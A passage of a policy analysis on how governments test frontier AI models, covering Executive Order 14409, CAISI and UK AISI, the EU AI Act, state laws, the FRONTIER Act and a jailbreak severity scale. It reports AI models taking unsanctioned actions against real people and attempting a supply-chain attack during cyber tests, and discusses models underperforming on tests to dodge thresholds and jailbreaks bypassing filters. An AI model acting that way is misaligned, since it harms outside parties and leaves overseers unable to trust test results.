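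### Legal standing and Executive Order 14409

Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. UK AISI has no regulatory powers either. Congress is considering bills that would establish CAISI in law, which would at least make it harder for an administration to sideline or abolish it. For now, the main American rules on testing before release come from Executive Order 14409.

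Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The process was to include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The wording is slightly unclear about whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or does both. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, interprets it as giving the director the final call on each model. The Commerce Department is consulted on the design of the process, but the order gives it no named role in the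 determination. The order does not mention CAISI.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The government's access comes before the release to those partners, which may be well before the public release. Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer that offered two days would still be within the terms of the order.

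An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. According to the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it a few hours before, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. A month is long enough to test a model on a cyber range but not to run a laboratory trial with novices. The shorter period matters less because the order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was dangerous only in biology would not be a covered frontier model.

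Section 3 also provides that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause stops an agency from citing section 3 as its authority for requiring a licence, but does not stop it from requiring one under another law. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter that used export-control law to require a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter was hard to reconcile with the spirit of the order, but it did not breach the clause in section 3.

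The order attaches no penalty to a designation and gives the NSA no deadline for answering a developer. It provides no appeal, and under section 5 it creates no rights enforceable in court. If the NSA overestimates a model's capabilities, the developer's only remedy under the order is to decline to take part, which few developers would see as a free choice after June.

### Distance from political leaders

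CAISSI's informal link to the White House could help it. The people who decided the Fable case had access to the president and CAISI did not, so even an excellent test result might have made no difference. The Associated Press reports that some people expect the new arrangement to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear officials will alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry.

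Political pressure could also exaggerate a finding. An administration quarrelling with a developer, as this one was with Anthropic in June, might welcome that. Joshua Rovner's work on intelligence suggests that leaders put the most pressure on analysts after committing themselves in public. Trump called the gravest AI risks a hoax in September, so muting findings currently looks like the greater danger. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISSI finding.

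Burns's removal is hard to judge. A government can reasonably worry that someone who recently left a company may be too kind to it or too harsh. But many of the people who know how to test these models learned at the companies that build them. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI, and UK AISI employs people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Burns could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic. His dismissal after four days showed other candidates that ties to a former employer could end their careers in government.

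UK AISI is also close to political leaders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the interim director appointed in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced AI. According to Transformer, these ties give the institute more influence across government than CAISI has.

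Britain has not tested the arrangement very hard. Most of the models that UK AISI reports on come from American or Chinese companies, so a damaging finding rarely embarrasses British ministers or a major British employer, and nobody knows how the institute would fare if one did.

Two of CAISSI's duties can conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the center's duties both unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An official report that an American model is dangerous would help foreign regulators justify regulating it.

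Testers can combine influence and independence more easily if they are well away from ministers when they produce a result and close to them when they deliver it. CAISI chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing any scores, which leaves less room for later pressure. A fixed term for the director would also limit the room for pressure. A right to brief the president's advisers in person would give CAISI influence without White House supervision of its tests.

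### What CAISI stopped publishing

The centre's halt on publishing its research, which Associated Press reported in November, was not total. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, the joint results on Kimi K3 followed within a week, and an assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared in September. All three models are Chinese. Either officials lifted the halt for foreign models or it never applied to them.

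CAISSI also continues to publish guidance. In October it helped issue NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which covers AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift.

CAISI has not published a full assessment of a current American model. Its last full assessments of American models seem to be two joint tests with UK AISI in late 2024, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since then, American models have appeared in its public reports mainly as comparisons for Chinese ones. CAISI therefore had no regular series on American models when the June halt came, and the halt made one less likely to start.

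UK AISI has published results on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as well as problems with its own testing. In August it disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests (MLex, *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts*, 2026). It changed its testing protocols and later published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, so other testers could learn from the mistake.

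### The unpublished framework

The White House says it finished the voluntary framework on 1 August but has described the contents only in general terms. Allen (2026) complains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the public does not know which companies take part or what legal authority the framework rests on. Allen works for Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that requested the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September.

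He says the framework covers models whose developers do not release their code. If that is right, the framework may leave out open-weight models from American companies, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

The White House science office soon released 132 pages, but almost everything in them was blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record. The government declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

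When the White House refused to release its AI framework records, it provided an index of them, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. The 30 records total 60 pages. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order on AI security, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release.

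The earliest of those messages dates from 25 June, so officials were clearing named customers for early access five weeks before the framework was ready. These records suggest that the executive branch has been helping to choose who gets some products first, but they do not establish Allen's broader claim that it is "choosing which companies can release their products".

The government's grounds for secrecy have also shifted. In September a White House spokesperson argued that the government need not share material widely just because it is unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* likewise describes the benchmarks as classified and the framework as unclassified. But in October the government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies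 only to classified information. The framework may contain classified passages, or someone may have classified it later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions.

### Secrecy and publication

Governments have good reasons to keep some of this material secret. Hickok, who criticises the order, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Secrecy also keeps test questions out of training data. A published list of trusted partners would show hackers which organisations have early access to a powerful cyber tool. Developers may also share more information with a tester who will not publish it.

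Secrecy also hides mistakes, and outsiders still cannot check the government's own tests of Fable. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that secret criteria invite both corruption and avoidable errors. She is arguing for her client, but the concern is reasonable when the same officials can favour one company and punish another. Hickok adds that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress.

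The two sides are partly talking about different documents. A test question loses its value once it is public, but a score usually does not. CAISI kept the tasks in PortBench private and published each model's results. It is hard to see how attackers could use procedural rules, such as how a company applies for review, how long the review lasts and who makes the decision.

Whether to publish the threshold is harder to decide. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. If the score reflected the model's real ability, the threshold would have served its purpose. If the model were only underperforming on the test, publishing the threshold would do harm. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer with a reason to cheat may learn its score anyway, while the public does not.

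Delaying publication can resolve many of the remaining conflicts. Security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw, allow time for a repair and then publish. UK AISI has explored the same approach for AI safeguards. It says its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, some of which it helped to fix. A government could publish pre-release test results on the day the model comes out, leaving out any weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed.

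In their October guidance, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA ask companies to share information publicly after an incident. This request would be more persuasive if the government published the seven pages on how it reviews the companies' models.

### Recording disagreement

When American intelligence agencies disagree, they usually give leaders a joint estimate that records the dissents. Executive Order 14409 has no similar process. The NSA's director consults other officials and then decides. If CISA thinks the NSA has overrated a model, the order does not require anyone to record that disagreement.

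A joint estimate on a model could be short, and the interagency taskforce that CAISI convenes already includes experts from across government who could write it. The estimate should record disagreements about the capability, the safeguards and the threat separately. The Energy Department's dissent in the 2002 estimate on Iraq had little effect because it disputed the evidence about aluminum tubes but not the overall conclusion. The AI estimate should also list what each dissenter has tested, because an agency that has run the model for three weeks deserves more weight than one that has only read a summary.

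To illustrate with invented numbers, an estimate on the evening of 12 June might have shown the NSA putting the chance that Amazon's technique unlocks Mythos's cyber abilities at 40%, and CAISI putting it at 10% because it suspected that weaker models could do the same work. Both might have agreed that running the same tasks on GPT-5.5 would narrow their disagreement and take a few hours. A president who read that would probably have waited until the next morning.

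Opponents of a restriction would quote any dissent that became public. Officials might also use it as a reason to delay, as those at the National War College did in Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment. Whoever writes the estimate can limit this by stating when a disagreement does not affect the decision. If a warning to hospitals makes sense at any probability above 1%, estimates of 10% and 40% both support it. The disagreement would matter for a restriction that required a probability of at least 20%.

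### A team that argues the other side

A government could also set up a standing team to challenge each finding before it reaches ministers. But everyone knows that such a team has orders to disagree, which weakens its challenges. Before the Abbottabad raid, the Red Team gave low estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was there, and Friedman and Zeckhauser would have discounted them for this reason.

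The team would be more useful if it proposed checks instead of estimating probabilities. On Iraq's aluminium tubes, it could have asked for the dimensions of Iraq's own rockets. On Fable, it could have asked whether a cheaper model found the same flaws. A good check is worth running whatever the motives of whoever suggested it. The team should also challenge reassuring results, for example by asking whether the testers gave the model enough tokens or whether anyone confirmed that the filters were on.

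CAISSI would struggle to pay for this from $10 million a year. It and UK AISI could give each other second opinions, and their joint work on Kimi K3 shows that they can cooperate quickly. But two teams that plan a test together and use the same benchmark will share some of its errors. To really challenge each other's findings, they would have to work separately first and compare results afterwards. Washington would also have to let the British team keep its access, which the June controls took away.

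### Scoring the testers

A government could find out how far to trust its testers' forecasts by recording them and comparing them with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

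A testing body could make narrow forecasts that can be scored later, such as the probability that someone will publish a universal jailbreak within three months of release, or that a developer's repair will withstand 60 days of attack. These are better to score than the broad claim that a model is dangerous, because a government that acts on that claim may prevent the harm that would have proved it right.

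A body would need to make a fair number of forecasts to build a useful record. Suppose events it gives a 20% chance happen 40% of the time. With ten such forecasts, there would still be about a 17% chance that two or fewer came true, which would make the body look accurate or even too pessimistic. With thirty, the chance that six or fewer came true would be only about 2%. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, so making one or two forecasts with each would already have produced enough forecasts.

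Someone outside the testing body should do the scoring. In the United States, the natural choice is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, but Hickok notes that the executive order gives it no role.

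## Rules that tie a finding to an action

A government is free to ignore a testing body's reports, even if that body has an excellent record. A trigger rule removes some of that freedom by fixing in advance which finding leads to which action.

The Delaney Clause, part of American food law since 1958, is a strict example. It bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. In 1977, studies of rats led the agency to propose a ban on saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on sale in the United States. Congress suspended the ban within months, and later research found that saccharin causes tumours in rats through a process that does not occur in people. The clause sets no deadline for acting on a finding. The FDA banned the dye Red No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 because it caused tumours in rats,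 but did not revoke its approval for food until 2025.

### How a trigger rule works and where it can fail

A complete trigger rule defines a finding, names a body to declare it, requires a response, sets a deadline and provides a way to appeal. For example, a law could require the Commerce Department to limit a model to approved users within 14 days if CAISI finds that the model completes the cyber range The Last Ones in at least 5 of 10 attempts. The developer could appeal to a court.

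Chance affects whether a model meets this definition. A model that succeeds 40% of the time in the long run would still reach 5 out of 10 in about 37% of tests, and one that succeeds 60% of the time would fall short in about 17%. Using a hundred attempts would cut both errors to 3% or less, but would cost ten times as much. The law would also have to specify how many tokens each attempt may use and which version of the model counts. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 3 times out of 10 in April 2026, and a newer version succeeded 6 times out of 10 by May, so the rule would have applied only to the newer version.

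A rule that names a single body to make the finding avoids an argument about whose result counts, but it gives people a reason to control that body. An official who wants to avoid triggering the action can replace the body's director, cut its budget or not order the test.

A rule may require a response that does not suit the case. The hypothetical rule would have changed almost nothing for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had already limited that model to selected users. The rule would also do little about a model whose weights anyone can download.

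The most important detail of a deadline is what happens if it passes before testing is finished. If the release goes ahead, an underfunded tester in effect approves every model it cannot finish testing. If the hold continues, the tester can block a model by doing nothing.

Governments face a similar choice about whether a restriction stays in force during an appeal. If it does, a mistaken restriction harms the developer until the court rules, perhaps for months. If the appeal suspends the restriction, the developer can publish the weights before the ruling.

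### The EU's AI Act, step by step

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use its powers over general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. The strongest apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

A case can start with a scientific panel of 60 independent experts recruited by the European Commission. Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, an alert requires a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 of the 60.

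| Step | Condition in the Act | Evidence of danger needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the panel | "Reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level | A suspicion backed by facts and reasons |
| Request for documents and information | The Commission needs them to check that the developer is complying | None |
| Evaluation of the model by the AI Office | The documents are insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk | Little; an alert is enough |
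| Request to reduce the risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" | Test results that support the concern |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step is "necessary and appropriate" | No specific standard |
| Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke a duty, intentionally or negligently | None; the Commission has to prove the breach |

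The evaluation is the most useful step in a dispute, because the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to test it. A developer that refuses access risks a fine. CAISI and UK AISI have no such power over developers.

The Act states a higher standard for asking a developer to add safeguards than for taking its model off the market. EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a withdrawal as for added safeguards. But the Act does not specify how much, and a developer facing withdrawal over a contested evaluation would surely raise that question on appeal.

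The Act does not require the Commission to take any of these steps, even if 31 experts send an alert. After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers, and the Act sets no deadline for it to answer the panel.

Developers get more protection than Anthropic had in June 2026. The Commission must normally give them at least ten working days to respond before it imposes a measure, though it can shorten this period in an emergency. They can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before it closes the case. Such commitments could settle some disputes even if the two sides still disagree about what the tests show.

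The Act is weaker before release because it exempts research and development on models that are not yet on the market. This exemption is at issue in the Commission's planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. A finding from an internal test may therefore require no action until the model is on the market, which would be too late for a model with open weights.

### The state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three apply mainly to the largest developers and rely on published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents.

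California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

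SB 53 requires developers to report incidents such as a death caused by the theft of a model's weights, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. An alarming test result does not count. Amazon's discovery of a way around Claude Fable 5's filters would probably not have counted either, because nobody was hurt. Test results reach the state mainly through the reports that developers publish and, in California, through regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

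SB 53 lets a company create a trigger for itself, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If the framework rules out releasing a model above some threshold and the company releases one anyway, California's attorney general can sue, but the company chooses the threshold. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

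None of the three laws appears to require a state to act on a finding. New York came closest to a rule with automatic consequences. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban.

### The bills in Congress

The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish CAISI in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call (2026). The House Science Committee sent the bill to the full House in June 2026 by 29 votes to 0. The bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST, Transformer reports. It would not require anyone to act on the findings of the centre's testers.

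Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, the same month. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish risk frameworks and hire licensed auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The auditors could make recommendations but not enforce them. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years (Nextgov, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Most Democrats thought this override was too broad, which left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, and its sponsors turned to separate bills.

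#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, has nearly every part of a trigger rule (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to state the basis for each order and what would end it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

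The largest developers would also have to hire licensed private assessors. An assessor that judged a risk to be imminent would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would only have to consider the referral.

The central definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cause trouble in a dispute. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, without specifying a probability. It defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", but a model that could help build a weapon today already poses a present risk, so the word "imminent" may add very little.

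The bill is also unclear about what baseline a model should be compared against. For weapons, it counts only help that is "not publicly available", so a developer could argue that rival models on sale already offer the same help. But a separate clause excludes information only if people can find it somewhere "other than a foundation model", which suggests that rival models don't count as public sources. Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 was that weaker models could do everything Amazon's researchers had shown. The bill doesn't settle whether that defence would be relevant, so the two sides could spend the whole 45 days arguing about it.

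The bill probably would not have prevented the June shutdown, because a provisional order can take effect without notice if the Secretary thinks the danger leaves no time for it. But the Secretary would have had to say what the danger was and what would end the order. The bill would make these orders the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still cite a different ground, and Howard Lutnick cited military-intelligence uses in June.

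LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was rewriting it in November and might go ahead without Obernolte. The original would override state laws on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk, while the new version would override only weaker ones.

Any of these bills that has not become law by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends and will have to be reintroduced in the next one. In the new Senate, a bill will need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats, with 56 senators, would need 4 Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump, who opposes binding AI rules, would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Democrats will have at least 259 representatives, so an override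 would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

### A compulsory test that cannot block a release

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that CAISI test every frontier model before release but have no power to block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to finish its tests on time.

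The proposal also relies on terms it does not define, including "severe risk". Khan cites a discouraging precedent, a 2022 law in which Congress required companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of which incidents they had to report.

A test that cannot block a release still has some value, because officials would learn about a danger beforehand and a developer that ignored a bad result would be in a weak position if victims later sued. But the test only helps if somebody else can act on it. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argued against an early version of the administration's plans on the grounds that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in a test that cannot delay its products.

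OpenAI wanted its proposed federal rules to replace the state ones. Khan warns that if Congress overrode the state laws before CAISI had working tests, neither set of rules would operate for a time. The original FRONTIER Act carries a similar risk because it would give developers a year to publish their federal frameworks. If it overrode the state laws immediately, developers might have no duty to publish a framework during that year.

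### Amodei's plan

Anthropic proposed a stronger test eight days after OpenAI. Khan compares it to aircraft certification, because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Dario Amodei expanded on this idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026).

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles:

- Developers would assess the risks when they begin training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
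- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, and officials could block a release, or internal training or use, if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait.
- Officials could block a model that reached a given level of capability without safety and security measures to match.

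The waiting period is the closest thing to an automatic trigger in these proposals, because it would start without a decision by an official. It could slow development considerably. If each generation of models took 90 days to build and depended entirely on the one before, a 90-day wait would halve the pace. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the older model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own.

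Amodei calls the plan "an early outline" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026), and it is not a bill. It doesn't specify which capabilities would count or what risk is unacceptable, the points that testers and developers dispute most. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Some critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

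### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic said it began drafting its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale because governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. The draft it published after Fable returned runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Assessors score each jailbreak on four things. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Breadth is the number of targets and kinds of attack it works for. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of it. The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise if they think it understates the danger, but may not lower. If capability gain is zero, the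 scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Suppose someone posts a prompt online that bypasses a model's filters and gets it to look for SQL injection flaws, a common weakness that lets attackers read a website's database. The prompt works on the first attempt and also gets the model to find several other kinds of flaw. It receives the maximum score for discoverability and would score highly for breadth and ease of weaponisation. But free scanners and older models find all the same flaws, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

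If the same prompt also produces expert-level attacks that no available tool can match, the capability gain score rises from zero to the maximum. If the other three scores are also at their maximum, the jailbreak is CJS-4. The level can therefore depend entirely on a comparison with other models, which was the subject of the dispute over Fable.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would also score CJS-0, but the researchers' tasks were too easy to reveal a larger gain. An official who receives that score should ask whether anyone tried the jailbreak on a task that weaker models could not do.

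The score also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell then would have been severe, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. For the same reason, if one developer released a capable model without safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models would score lower.

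The scale is not yet a trigger rule because no government action depends on it. Anthropic has promised only to start work on a fix immediately for the most severe class. Ordinary software security offers a precedent for going further. In 2019 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix critical flaws in their internet-facing systems within 15 days and high-severity ones within 30, based on a standard severity score. That order was easy to justify because installing a patch is not very disruptive, even if the score is wrong. Shutting down a model is far more disruptive, so a government should not order a shutdown based on a score that the model's own developer has calculated.

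### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof decides the outcome when the evidence is ambiguous. In the earlier example, two conflicting tests left a 13% chance that the model was dangerous. If the state had to show that danger was more likely than not, it would lose and the model would stay on sale. The developer would also lose if it had to show that the chance was below 1%, and the model would then stay off the market. The developer could lose even if both tests were negative, because the tests might share errors.

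Neither rule matches the action threshold in that example, which was 5%. The burden of proof would matter less if the law specified how probable a danger must be to justify action, given the harm it could do and the drawbacks of the response. The FRONTIER Act comes close in one place, where it defines risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. But this standard applies to private assessors, not to the Secretary's emergency orders.

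There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on developers. They have the models, the logs and most of the experts, and a developer that has to prove safety has no reason to hide test results or delay testing. Hatheway compares AI with medicines, which the FDA requires companies to put through clinical trials. The comparison is imperfect because a drug has a defined use, while a model can do almost anything. A developer would have to show that nobody could cause a disaster with the model, and current tests cannot show this. In February 2026, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state weapons programmes. A strict rule would have kept that model and every stronger one since off the market.

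Putting the burden of proof on the state protects companies from officials who act on a hunch or a grudge. But it works badly when the state cannot get the evidence, and CAISI still tests closed models only with their developers' consent. The EU's approach is better in this respect because the Commission has to justify its measures but can demand access to the model first.

Dividing the burden of proof seems more workable than either extreme. The state would have to show that a model has a dangerous capability, which tests can show fairly well. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards meet a stated standard, for example that skilled testers had failed to find a universal jailbreak in 2,000 hours. Amodei's fifth principle could work this way. Fable would probably have met such a standard in June, since testers had spent thousands of hours on it. Amazon's discovery would then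 have raised the narrow question of whether the technique was universal, which the two sides could have tested.

### Triggers that age and triggers that invite gaming

Fixed triggers go out of date because a cyber capability that is advanced today may later become routine defensive practice, as the Frontier Model Forum points out in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum's members are AI developers, who would benefit from looser rules, but the Log4Shell example supports the point.

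The computing thresholds in the American bills are hard to lower, which is a weakness because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lets officials raise that number but not lower it. If the computing power needed halves every year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today will take fewer than 10²⁶ in about 19 months, with the same abilities. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and requires a joint resolution of Congress to change it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The AI Act handles this better because the Commission can revise its threshold without new legislation and can designate a model that falls below it.

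A rule can measure each model against what is already available, as the jailbreak scale does. This keeps the trigger up to date but can miss a danger that grows in small steps, which an additional fixed limit on absolute ability could catch. Once attackers can download a model above that limit, restricting one more model achieves little. Passing the limit should then lead to a different response, such as an urgent programme to help hospitals and utilities defend themselves.

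The response can also be milder than a ban. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests a response for when a model passes a threshold for automating AI research. Companies would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer. A false alarm would then do less damage, so the threshold could be lower.

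Gaming is a harder problem. A developer that faces a 60-day wait after every large improvement can avoid it by releasing three small ones instead. It can also write a vague framework and fully comply with it. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. Regulators can block some of these tricks by comparing each model with a fixed reference model instead of its predecessor, and by keeping some test questions private. Evaluators inside the company could catch others, though Mowshowitz says developers have not given them the full access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

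Officials can game a rule as well, and discretion makes this easier. Under the EU's AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, a government could act on a weak finding about a company it disliked and ignore a strong one about a company it favoured. A fully automatic trigger would prevent this, but it could repeat the saccharin case.

A duty to respond would avoid both problems. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot order changes. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must by law reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A similar rule for AI could require the Commission or the Commerce Secretary to respond publicly within 14 days to an alert from the scientific panel or a licensed assessor, leaving out details that would help attackers. The government could still decide to do nothing, but it would have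 to explain why while there was still time to reverse that decision.
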